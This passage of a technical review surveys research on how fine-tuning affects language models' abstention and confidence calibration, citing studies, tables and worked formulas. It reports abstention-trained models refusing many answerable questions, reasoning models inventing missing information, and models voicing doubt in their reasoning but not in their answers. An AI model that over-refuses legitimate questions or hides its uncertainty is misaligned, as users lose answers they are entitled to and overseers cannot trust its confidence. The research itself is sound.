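The bigger problem appears when the test questions differ from the training questions. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on ParaRel, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts, and tested it on ParaRel and three other datasets. The table shows the percentage of all questions that each model answered correctly.

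| Test questions | Before training | R-Tuning | An and Xu's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 48.8 | 40.5 | 59.4 |
| TriviaQA | 68.4 | 26.3 | 61.7 |
| Natural Questions | 37.1 | 10.8 | 21.7 |
| SciQ | 65.3 | 14.6 | 52.4 |

A model that declined only the questions it would have got wrong would still get as many right as before. R-Tuning more than halved the number of questions the model got right on every dataset it had not trained on. The model seems to have learned the limits of its knowledge on ParaRel but applied what it learned badly to other datasets.

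An and Xu instead use reinforcement learning. For each question, the model writes ten answers, each followed by "sure" or "unsure", and a second model groups the answers by meaning. "Sure" earns a reward if the answer belongs to a group of at least five, and "unsure" earns one if it does not. A separate reward for correct answers keeps the model from confidently repeating one wrong answer. Training on the model's consistency carries over to new subjects better than training on a fixed list of known and unknown questions, but accuracy on Natural Questions still fell by about two fifths.

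An and colleagues stayed with supervised fine-tuning but dropped the doubtful cases, keeping only the quarter of questions farthest from their classifier's decision boundary. The improvement over R-Tuning was small, with a score combining correct answers and correct abstentions rising from 74.4 to 77.1 for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA. When they varied the share of known questions in the training set, accuracy and wrong answers rose together, and no mixture eliminated both excessive refusals and invented answers.

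### Rewards for declining

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the size of the reward for "I don't know" controls the balance between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, designed a more elaborate reward for Qwen2.5 3B Instruct. After some supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model on about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. On an answerable question, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0, and "I don't know" −1. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earned 0.3, plus another 0.7 if the model also correctly explained what was missing.

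On the paper's own test, refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, and accuracy on answerable ones rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. Wrongful refusals rose only slightly, from 18.8% to 20.4%. Without the penalty for wrongful refusals, their rate reached 36.2% and accuracy fell to 46.1%.

These results look much better than R-Tuning's, but the task is different. Liang and colleagues wanted the model to decline questions that nobody could answer from the information given, such as a mathematics problem with an undefined variable. The question about the Corvane 300's tank size has an answer. Under this reward, a model that lacks the answer scores 0 for a wrong guess and −1 for admitting that it doesn't know, so it should guess. A firm that wants a model to admit gaps in its knowledge would need to score the admission above the wrong guess.

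### The price of caution

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) used questions about the video game Minecraft to test several models trained to abstain. Of the 1,000 questions, 300 concern features that the game's wiki documented only after March 2025, such as the protection that copper horse armour gives. The models could consult five passages from an older copy of the wiki, which did not contain the answers to those 300 questions. An abstention counted as correct only if the model admitted that it lacked the knowledge, so claiming that copper horse armour does not exist did not count.

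Trust-Align 3B, a version of Qwen2.5 3B Instruct trained to abstain, correctly declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the original. Its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. In the 7-billion-parameter version, correct abstentions rose from 57.0% to 89.7% and accuracy fell from 57.9% to 24.5%.

The lost accuracy came almost entirely from refusals. Trust-Align 3B attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and on those it was about as accurate as the original model. The original had scored 43.2% on the questions that Trust-Align 3B declined, which means many of the refusals replaced correct answers. With Recall Rewrite, the model was much more selective about which biographies it declined.

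The test put Trust-Align at a slight disadvantage, because it was trained to answer only from the documents it is given, while DeclineCraft also accepts answers from a model's own knowledge. But the retrieved passages included the relevant one for 91% of the answerable questions, so this disadvantage can't explain most of the refusals.

Thakur and colleagues conclude that abstention training moves a model along the trade-off between declining and answering without improving that trade-off. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no special abstention training, declined 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 78.7% of the answerable ones.

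Their results for Abstain-R1 are somewhat more encouraging than that conclusion. This model uses its own prompt, and giving the same prompt to the untrained Qwen model raised its correct abstentions from 35.7% to 75.7%. Training raised them further, to 87.7%, while the share of answerable questions attempted fell only slightly, from 75.9% to 73.1%. Most of the gain came from the prompt, which fits the expression view, because a prompt can't give a model any new sense of its limits.

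### Training for reasoning

Developers now routinely train models to write out long reasoning before they answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that this training makes models worse at noticing when they can't answer. The benchmark has 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question asks for a dog's dose of a drug prescribed by body weight but leaves out the dog's weight.

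Researchers compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and abstention fell even on mathematics and science, the subjects where reasoning training helps most. They often made up the missing information. When the researchers let the Qwen-based model reason for longer, its accuracy rose but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

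But both of these models learned by imitating reasoning written by other models, so they provide little evidence about reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, a series of Llama-based models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, provides better evidence. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO mostly raised abstention, except that after supervised fine-tuning the model declined far fewer questions that left out necessary context. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, lowered abstention.

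Liang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they left unanswerable questions out of their training. Accuracy rose to 67.5%, the highest of all their versions, but the model declined only 4.4% of unanswerable questions. When every training question has an answer, the model is never rewarded for declining. Reinforcement learning does not always make models decline less, though. OLMo 3 7B declined slightly more biography requests after its reinforcement learning stage than before it.

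Kirichenko and colleagues found that the models expressed uncertainty more in their reasoning than in their final answers, which were often definite even when the reasoning contained doubt. This is some of the clearest evidence that models can have uncertainty that they leave out of their answers, since it is written out in the reasoning and can be found without a classifier.

Thakur and colleagues could separate the effect of reasoning from that of training, because 13 of their models can run with reasoning switched on or off. Without retrieved passages, switching it on significantly lowered correct abstention in 8 of the 13 and raised it in none, with an average fall of 14 points. In just over half of the lost abstentions, the model instead claimed that the thing in question did not exist. With retrieved passages, switching reasoning on did not change correct abstention overall.

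A reward can also correct for this. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) rewarded a model for stopping once it had found that information was missing. The model's reasoning on unanswerable questions became about half as long, and it guessed less often.

### Tuning on a new domain afterwards

Shi and colleagues' results suggest that a cautious chat model loses much of its caution when it is fine-tuned. They saw this after training on both HotpotQA and MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), which traces abstention to individual training examples, likewise cites earlier findings that fine-tuning can weaken abstention and that abstention training transfers poorly between domains.

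When Shi and colleagues mixed some "I don't know" examples into the domain data as a precaution, the gap between the model's refusal rates for unanswerable and answerable questions nearly disappeared on the test of non-existent concepts. It was 1.4 points after training on HotpotQA and 2.7 after MedMCQA. The model kept its accuracy on the medical task (10.35% against 10.30%) but declined almost every question in the abstention test. It may have learned to answer questions that looked like the domain data and decline the rest. A model trained this way for the sprayer firm could refuse to name the capital of Mongolia and still invent a tank size for the Corvane 900, unless the "I don't know" examples included sprayers that do not exist.

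## Whether fine-tuning makes confidence less reliable

A firm that can't rely on its model to decline questions could instead show customers only the answers that the model gives with at least 80% confidence, and pass the rest to staff. This works only if the confidence score is reliable. Instruction tuning usually makes a model's token probabilities overconfident on multiple-choice questions. The evidence on written answers and on stated confidence is more mixed. In the one study here that varies the share of unknown facts, calibration worsens most when the model trains on facts it already knows.

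### Measuring calibration and ranking

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. It then averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin.

Suppose the sprayer firm's model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 of its answers with 90% confidence, and 45 of those are right. It gives the other 40 with 60% confidence, and 24 of those are right. Accuracy is 75% in one bin and 60% in the other, so the gaps are 0.15 and 0:

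ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09

This is an error of 9 percentage points. A lower ECE is better, but ECE doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) measures ranking instead. It discards answers one at a time, starting with the least confident, and tracks the average quality of those that remain. It then compares the area under this curve with the areas for a random order and for an ideal order, which discards the worst answers first:

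PRR = (confidence order − random order) / (ideal order − random order)

A PRR of 1 means the confidence ranking matches the ideal order, 0 means it is no better than chance, and a negative value means it is worse than chance. For example, suppose four answers are wrong, right, wrong and right, in rising order of confidence. If we remove the three least confident answers one at a time, the share of right answers among those left goes from 1/2 to 2/3, 1/2 and then 1, which averages 0.667. The ideal order averages 0.792 and a random order 0.5. With these averages in place of the areas, PRR is (0.667 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5), or 0.57.

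Another ranking measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Confidence scores unrelated to correctness give an AUROC of 0.5.

A model can rank its answers well by confidence and still state inaccurate percentages. If the firm relabelled every 90% in the example as 75%, ECE would fall to zero, but the order of the answers, and therefore the PRR, would stay the same. Good ranking is enough for a firm that only wants to send the least certain tenth of answers to its staff, but if it wants to tell customers that an answer is 90% certain, it also needs good calibration.

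### Instruction tuning usually raises calibration error

Calibration plots in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report showed that the model was well calibrated after pretraining and much less so after further training. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether this holds for six recent open models. They compared each base model with its instruction-tuned version on MMLU, using the probabilities of the answer letters as confidence. They also ran the tuned models with and without the chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. The table gives ECE in percentage points.

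| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Instruction-tuned, with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

On average, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and ECE by 13.1 points. Using the chat template raised ECE by another 2.74 points. ECE rose more for the smaller model in each family. With the template, Gemma 3 4B was right 58% of the time, so its ECE of 42 points is about what it would be if the model were 100% confident in every answer.

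This comparison can't show which stage of training made confidence less reliable, because developers usually follow supervised fine-tuning with training on human preferences. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work in which the reward models used at that later stage gave higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they were correct.

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about supervised fine-tuning in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, because they did the training themselves. They fine-tuned three base models on each of two instruction datasets and tested them on two multiple-choice benchmarks in up to 42 languages. ECE rose in 10 of the 12 comparisons. On GlobalMMLU, a translated version of MMLU, it rose from 2.3 to about 7 points for Llama 3.1 8B with either dataset. For Gemma 2 2B, it rose from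 5.1 to 31.7 points with one dataset and to 18.5 with the other, so the choice of data can matter a great deal. Both exceptions were Mistral 7B on the harder benchmark, where ECE fell from 15.0 to about 13 points.

The harm also reached languages that the instruction data did not contain. In Yoruba, for example, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same.

A low starting ECE does not always mean that a model's confidence is useful, though. The base version of Gemma 2 2B answered 33% of the GlobalMMLU questions correctly, while guessing among four options would get 25%. A model that knows so little can get a low ECE just by spreading its probability almost evenly over the options.

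### Confidence keeps rising after accuracy stops

One simple explanation is the next-token loss, or cross-entropy. The loss on a target is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives it. The loss is 0.105 at *p* = 0.9 and 0.010 at *p* = 0.99. Training therefore still rewards raising *p* from 0.9 to 0.99, and then to 0.999, even though the model already gives the right answer at 0.9.

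In pretraining, the same loss encourages good calibration. If "twelve" follows a certain kind of phrase 70% of the time in the corpus, the model minimises its average loss by giving "twelve" a probability of 70%. A fine-tuning set is much smaller, and the model may see each question several times, always with the same answer, so the loss is lowest when that answer has a probability of 100%. The model can reduce its loss by becoming more confident in general, which also raises its confidence on questions outside the training set.

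Checking accuracy on held-out questions does not reveal overconfidence. Suppose a model is right on 80% of held-out questions with two options each, and its confidence rises from 80% to 95% on all of them. Accuracy stays at 80%, but the average loss rises from 0.50 to 0.64 because the wrong answers add much more to it. A developer who also tracks held-out loss would notice the change.

In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that expected calibration error (ECE) was lowest early in training and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. They observed this in two image classifiers and in Llama 3 8B, which they fine-tuned on the school science questions of ARC-Challenge. A developer who stops training when accuracy peaks may therefore stop too late for good calibration.

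### Known facts do more harm to calibration than unknown ones

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, tested how the share of unknown data in the training set affects calibration. They used Gekhman and colleagues' SliCK method to classify the questions in OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science dataset, as known or unknown to Llama 3 8B. They then fine-tuned the model on six sets of equal size, ranging from all unknown to all known.

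Calibration got worse as the share of known questions rose. Replacing even a fifth of the unknown questions with known ones raised ECE. The pattern held on two other test sets, with three other models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, and after full fine-tuning as well as LoRA. It also held when the model wrote out its answers to the medical questions in MedMCQA.

The training curves fit the explanation based on cross-entropy. During training on known questions, test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but confidence kept rising. During training on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. After 600 steps, the model trained on known questions had an average confidence above 85% on both its right and its wrong answers. Confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better in the model trained on unknown questions, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.77.

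This is compatible with the experiments on forgetting, which measured accuracy rather than calibration. Fine-tuning on unknown facts makes a model less accurate on what it used to know, while known facts raise its confidence beyond what its accuracy justifies. Filtering out unknown facts, which prevented most of the late forgetting in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, could therefore make a model more overconfident. Removing known facts does not reliably fix this. When Wang and colleagues deleted a quarter of the known examples, calibration improved on ARC-Challenge but worsened on OpenBookQA.

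There is also too little evidence for the sprayer firm to conclude that its unfamiliar catalogue is good for calibration. Wang and colleagues did not test confidence in forgotten facts or in answers about things that do not exist. Unknown questions may also be harder, in which case the benefit comes from their difficulty rather than from the new facts. If confidence rises because the model has already fitted its targets, unknown facts should also start to raise it once the model has learned them, so the firm could lose the benefit by training until the model knows every tank size.

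### Written answers give a mixed picture

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) provides evidence that fine-tuning does not consistently make confidence less reliable. The study fine-tuned six models, from the small, older BART Base to Qwen 2.5 14B, on three tasks: translating English into Afrikaans, answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). It scored confidence in 12 ways, giving 216 combinations of task, model and confidence score. Measured by PRR, confidence became less reliable in 112 combinations (43 of them statistically significant) and more reliable in 104 (47 of them statistically significant).

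The near-even split may be partly an artefact. One of the 12 scores is average token entropy, which is high when a model is uncertain, so it has to be reversed before it can serve as a confidence score. In the published results, its changes are nearly equal and opposite to those for average token probability. For BART on SQuAD, PRR rose by 0.63 with probability and fell by 0.64 with entropy. The two scores normally identify the same answers as doubtful, so they should have improved together. The most likely explanation is that the researchers did not reverse entropy or several similar scores. If so, many of the improvements and deteriorations are the same change with opposite signs, and a near-even split would be expected.

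Average token probability needs no reversing, so its results are safer to use. Its PRR improved after fine-tuning in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task: all six on SQuAD, five on translation and only two on mathematics. Fine-tuning therefore does not always make confidence worse at ranking answers, and its effect seems to depend heavily on the task.

The result also depends on the starting point of the comparison. Before fine-tuning, some models continued the text instead of doing the task, so their scores did not measure attempts at an answer. When the study used the end of the first epoch as the starting point instead, PRR was lower at the end of training in 110 combinations, but only two of the drops were statistically significant.

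The researchers also followed individual answers from the first epoch to the end of training. Average token probability tended towards overconfidence. For Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD, 51% of answers gained confidence while getting worse, and 12% lost confidence while getting better. A score based on differences between repeated samples tended towards underconfidence. This result is less certain because the score rises with uncertainty, so unless the researchers reversed it, closer agreement between samples would have counted as a loss of confidence.

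Confidence was also slightly higher for questions that resembled the training data, on both SQuAD and GSM8K. A question about the tank size of the Corvane 900 is nearly identical to hundreds of questions in the catalogue data, so the model could give an invented answer with enough confidence to pass the firm's cutoff.

### How far the two cases conflict

The studies of instruction tuning measure calibration, while *Confident in a Confidence Score* uses PRR, which measures how well confidence scores rank answers. If fine-tuning raised every score by a similar amount, calibration could get much worse while the ranking stayed the same. PRR would not detect the harm that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found, and ECE, a measure of calibration, can miss changes in ranking.

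They also start from different baselines. Base models already do fairly well on MMLU and are well calibrated on it, so a general rise in confidence mostly makes their calibration worse. A model that can't yet translate into Afrikaans can improve much more with fine-tuning, and its confidence scores may become more informative as it learns the task.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from how studies measure confidence. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three multiple-choice tests. The instruction-tuned versions had higher ECE in all nine comparisons when confidence was based on answer probabilities, but lower ECE in six of the nine when the models stated their confidence as a percentage.

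Instruction tuning raised stated confidence in every comparison. Whether this improved calibration depended on how far confidence started below accuracy. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B stated an average confidence of 49% on easy science questions and got 82% of them right. After tuning, it stated 90% with the same accuracy, and ECE fell from 33.0 to 8.5 points. On MMLU, its average confidence rose from 48% to 92%, but the tuned model was right only 68% of the time, and ECE rose from 16.6 to 23.7 points.

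Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated confidence became less reliable in all six of their models. But they asked each model about all four options in turn, so three quarters of the answers it judged were wrong. A model that approves proposed answers too readily does badly on that test. Proskurina and colleagues, by contrast, asked only about the answer the model had chosen.

The evidence that fine-tuning makes confidence less reliable is therefore strongest for answer probabilities on multiple-choice knowledge tests. For written answers, developers can't predict whether confidence will become better or worse at ranking them, so they have to measure it. When they stop training also matters, because PRR could fall by as much as 0.29 from one epoch to the next.

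### Medical models and scientific documents

Fewer studies test specialist models, and few of those compare matched models. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical data. The models had to choose the definition of a medical term and judge whether a term in a patient's notes was jargon. UltraMedical was more overconfident on both tasks. It was also slightly less accurate at choosing definitions (74.1% against 76.1%) and clearly less accurate at spotting jargon (53.1% against 58.8%).

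Much of UltraMedical's trouble in the jargon task came from a bias towards calling terms jargon. It got 368 questions wrong that the general model got right, and in 367 of them it called an ordinary term jargon. Its preference for the wrong option in these cases was about twice as strong, on average, as the general model's preference in its own errors. Medical training seems to have made it confident that terms in clinical notes are usually specialised. This evidence is useful, but it covers only one pair of models on two rather artificial tasks.

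Comparisons of unrelated models give conflicting results. In *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a medical model that answers questions about images had an average ECE of 44 points, compared with 28 for a general model. *Fact or Guesswork?* (2025) found that medical models looked better calibrated than general ones on short medical judgments, although one of them, Meditron 7B, was overconfident when its confidence was between 40% and 80%. These models differ in much more than their medical training, so the differences in calibration may have other causes.

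Lee, Sung and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to the sprayer firm's in *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA*. They used LoRA to fine-tune models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on question-answer pairs from 500 scientific and technical documents, then asked further questions without showing the documents. Confidence was a poor guide to correctness both before and after training, with an ECE of 48 to 72 points and an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.81.

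Fine-tuning is unlikely to have caused that, because it had little effect of any kind. The models answered at most 3.4% of the questions correctly from memory, and training had barely improved their answers. The confidence score was the average probability of the tokens in an answer, which can be high for a fluent answer that is wrong. For the firm, this suggests that training a model on a new field's documents may not make it better at judging its own answers about that field.

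Fine-tuning can also produce excellent calibration. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) trained models to predict users' next "like" in Luxembourgish data. The tuned 8-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.56 points, and a 3-billion-parameter model had 0.87. The larger model's average confidence was 78% when it was right and 66% when it was wrong. This may be because people's likes are partly unpredictable, unlike a fixed fact such as the Corvane 300's tank size. Similar cases in the training data then have different outcomes, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each outcome occurs.

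### LoRA and full fine-tuning

The evidence doesn't support relying on LoRA to preserve calibration better than full fine-tuning, even though it changes fewer weights. Wang and colleagues saw the same effect of known data with both methods, and Xie and colleagues measured an ECE of 17 points on ARC-Challenge after using LoRA.

Two direct comparisons of LoRA and full fine-tuning used RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model that classifies text. *HypeLoRA* (2026) found that the two methods led to similar calibration on a collection of language tasks. In *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and expected calibration error (ECE) was 1.8 points after full fine-tuning and about 15 after LoRA. The fully fine-tuned model was also more confident, at 96% on average compared with 76–80%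 for LoRA, but it was well calibrated because its accuracy was similarly high. This result comes from a single training run.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes the training target so that 100% confidence is no longer ideal. With four options and a smoothing rate of 0.1, the target is 92.5% for the right option and 2.5% for each of the others. Pushing the right option's probability above 92.5% raises the loss. In ordinary language-model training, the rest of the probability is spread over the whole vocabulary.

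Huang and colleagues found that label smoothing lowered ECE in all 12 of their comparisons and had little effect on accuracy. The largest drop was for Gemma 2 2B on GlobalMMLU, from 31.7 to 4.4 points. Label smoothing also helped in languages absent from the instruction data.

Xie and colleagues got less consistent results with Llama 3 8B. Label smoothing halved ECE on SciQ, from 6.4 to 3.2 points, but only reduced it from 17.2 to 15.2 on ARC-Challenge, where accuracy also fell by 1.5 points. Label smoothing did not help when they trained on the easy part of ARC and tested on the harder ARC-Challenge questions.

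Smoothing treats every training example alike, although some deserve more confidence than others. Xie and colleagues instead save a copy of the model from early in training, when it is best calibrated. As training continues, one penalty discourages predictions that differ from the copy's, and another uses the copy's internal features to estimate how typical each example is of its answer class. ECE on ARC-Challenge fell to 3.6 points, with accuracy almost unchanged. With a copy from later in training, ECE was 9.7 points, so much of the benefit comes from saving the copy early.

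Wang and colleagues found that examples the model already knows cause most of the overconfidence. Their method, CogCalib, therefore applies label smoothing or a similar penalty only to those examples, which it identifies by their low loss. This also avoids a drawback of smoothing every example, which made the model worse at learning the unknown ones.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects a model's confidence after training without changing its weights. The model computes a raw score for each option, then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the scores by a number *T* before this conversion, with *T* chosen to give the best fit on held-out questions. If two options have scores of 2 and 0, the model is 88% confident in the first. With *T* = 2, the scores become 1 and 0, and confidence drops to 73%. The first option still has the higher score,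 so accuracy does not change.

The table shows ECE in points for Llama 3 8B in Wang and colleagues' experiments. They chose *T* using held-out questions from the training dataset. CogCalib here uses label smoothing.

| Trained on | Tested on | No correction | Temperature scaling | CogCalib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | OpenBookQA | 11.2 | 9.9 | 2.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | ARC-Challenge | 16.5 | 12.3 | 4.8 |
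| OpenBookQA | Psychology questions in MMLU | 23.4 | 21.3 | 14.8 |
| MedMCQA, written answers | Health questions in MMLU | 16.5 | 36.8 | 8.8 |
| MedMCQA, written answers | OpenBookQA | 8.0 | 54.8 | 5.0 |

Temperature scaling modestly improved calibration when the test data resembled the training data, but made it much worse after training on written medical answers. In the last row, the model was right 65% of the time, so overconfidence could produce an ECE of at most 35 points. The ECE of 54.8 therefore means that the correction made the model severely underconfident. The researchers fitted *T* to the average token probability of written answers and then applied it to multiple-choice questions, so the change of format may have done more harm than the change of subject.

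If the sprayer firm fitted a temperature on catalogue questions, it should test that temperature on questions about capitals before using it for them. Temperature scaling also won't do much for a model that ranks its answers badly. Lee and colleagues found that rescaling their models' token probabilities did not consistently improve the ranking.

### Asking for confidence in a different way

Stated confidence can be made more reliable without any training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either as their own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, then asked how likely it was to be correct. The models were more confident in answers presented as their own. Presenting the answer as the user's lowered ECE by about 10 points on average when the researchers read the probability the model assigned to "true", by 18 when they asked for a percentage, and by 26 when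 they asked for a phrase such as "very high". A developer can do this with any chat model by sending the answer back in a new message.

### Training a model to state its confidence

A more ambitious approach is to fine-tune models on confidence estimates. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) did this with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They sampled several answers to each training question and measured how often the most common answer appeared. They then calculated how often answers with that level of agreement were correct, and trained the model to give its most common answer along with that percentage. For example, if answers that appeared in nine out of ten samples were correct only 60% of the time, the target confidence would be about 60%.

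The targets came from the model's own answers, so the training taught it no new facts and accuracy hardly changed. The table shows results for GPT-4.1-mini after training on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GSM8K and TriviaQA together. The last three tests, which cover common misconceptions, medicine and law, were not in the training data.

| Test questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
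|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 61 | 4 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K | 75 | 6 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | 42 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| TruthfulQA | 10 | 18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| MetaMedQA | 23 | 18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LegalBench | 33 | 20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

ECE fell so much on the first three tests partly because it started very high. An ECE of 75 points on GSM8K means the model was highly confident while getting at least three quarters of the answers wrong, so stating lower percentages would have removed most of the calibration error. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that the model learned to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

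Converting agreement into accuracy was essential for calibration. When the researchers trained the model to report raw agreement instead, ECE on the three training subjects was 25 to 40 points, because the model often repeated the same wrong answer. AUROC was about the same with or without the conversion.

The gains were much smaller on the new subjects. On TruthfulQA, the model got better at ranking its answers, but its confidence percentages became less accurate. A firm that wanted reliable percentages for its catalogue would therefore have to include catalogue questions in the confidence training and check other subjects separately.

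The skill also did not transfer between types of confidence judgment. Steyvers and colleagues trained a separate model to pick which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. This did not improve the percentages it stated for single questions, and training on percentages did not improve the comparisons. Training GPT-4.1-mini on both tasks together worked better, lowering ECE to 15 points on both the medical and the legal questions. On TruthfulQA, ECE was 13 points, still higher than the 10 points before any of this training.

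## Training methods that limit the damage

The best way to limit the damage from fine-tuning depends on whether the model has to learn new facts. If the sprayer firm only wants short, polite answers, it can use methods that keep new facts out of the weights, but these won't help if the model has to learn the tank sizes. In both cases, most experiments measured only factual forgetting, so a model that retains its earlier facts may still have become overconfident or stopped declining questions.

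### When the model needs no new facts

Early stopping and filtering each prevented most of the late forgetting in PaLM 2-S. Filtering requires testing the base model on every fact in the training data. Early stopping takes less work, but it depends on there being a point in training when the model has learned its task but few unknown facts.

Training on one kind of short question may well have such a point. But a real instruction set mixes many tasks, and a model might learn to keep its answers short in one epoch but need four to handle complaints well. By then it may have memorised the unknown facts in the easier examples.

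The closest evidence comes from image models. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) fine-tuned separate copies of a model on eight vision tasks and then merged them. When each copy stopped training at its own best time, the merged models were at least as good as when all copies stopped at the best common time. A developer who trains one model on all the tasks together can't stop at a different time for each task. The best stopping time can also differ between calibration and accuracy, since Xie and colleagues found that calibration was best well before accuracy peaked.

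Freezing some of a model's weights avoids the need to decide when to stop training. Kaplan and colleagues trained either the attention layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B or all or part of its feed-forward layers, and froze the other weights. They used their usual training set of half known and half unknown facts. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly at the end of training.

| Weights trained | Unknown training facts | Known training facts | Held-out known facts |
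|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| Feed-forward, output matrix only | 8.6 | 95.6 | 91.8 |
| Feed-forward, input matrices only | 24.2 | 97.7 | 88.3 |
| All feed-forward | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| All weights | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| All weights, known facts only | not in the data | 99.9 | 95.8 |

When only the attention weights were trained, the model learned the answer format but almost none of the new facts, and it kept nearly all its old ones. Among the other models, those that learned more new facts forgot more old ones. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that freezing weights reduces forgetting because it stops the model from learning new facts, whichever weights the developer freezes.

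Which weights are trained still matters. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, training all the attention weights did not prevent forgetting, so the researchers had to train just one of the four kinds of attention matrix and freeze everything else. A developer can check whether enough weights are frozen by tracking accuracy on some training facts that the model didn't know before fine-tuning. If accuracy rises, the model is learning new facts and needs more of its weights frozen.

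Ending training with known facts, as in KnownPatch, is an alternative that leaves all the weights trainable.

### Self-distillation

If the model has to learn new facts, the aim is to change its answers about Bergadena and leave its answers about Milan alone. Kaplan and colleagues do this with self-distillation, in three steps:

1. Train the model for one epoch on known facts only, so that it learns the format.
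2. Save a copy of the model at this point and freeze it. This copy is the teacher.
3. Continue training the model, now called the student, on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty for moving away from the teacher's outputs.

The loss in the third step is

loss = next-token loss + λ × τ² × KL(teacher, student)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's next-token probabilities are from the teacher's. It is the sum of p × log(p/q) over the vocabulary, where p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. The loss averages this sum over the tokens in the training text, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The temperature τ divides both models' raw scores before the comparison, and a value below 1 makes the most probable tokens count for more. Kaplan and colleagues used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

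For example, suppose the teacher assigns a probability of 90% to Italy and 10% to Greece as the location of a known town. If the student drifts to 85% and 15%, the divergence is 0.01. If it drifts to 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.23, so the penalty increases even though Italy is still the student's most likely answer.

It is less obvious how the student can learn anything new, because the penalty also applies to the new facts. With λ and τ both equal to 1, the loss on a token is lowest when the student's probabilities are halfway between the target and the teacher. If the teacher gives "Twelve" 10% and "Fifteen" 60%, and the target is "Twelve", the best values for the student are

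Twelve: (100% + 10%) / 2 = 55%

Fifteen: (0% + 60%) / 2 = 30%

"Twelve" is now the most probable answer, so the student has learned the fact. If the remaining 30% of the teacher's probability is on a third answer, the same calculation with τ = 0.5 gives "Twelve" a probability of about 61%.

This may be a problem for anyone who relies on token probabilities. A firm that shows customers only answers with at least 80% confidence might withhold most answers about the new facts, even though the model answers correctly. Kaplan and colleagues did not measure confidence.

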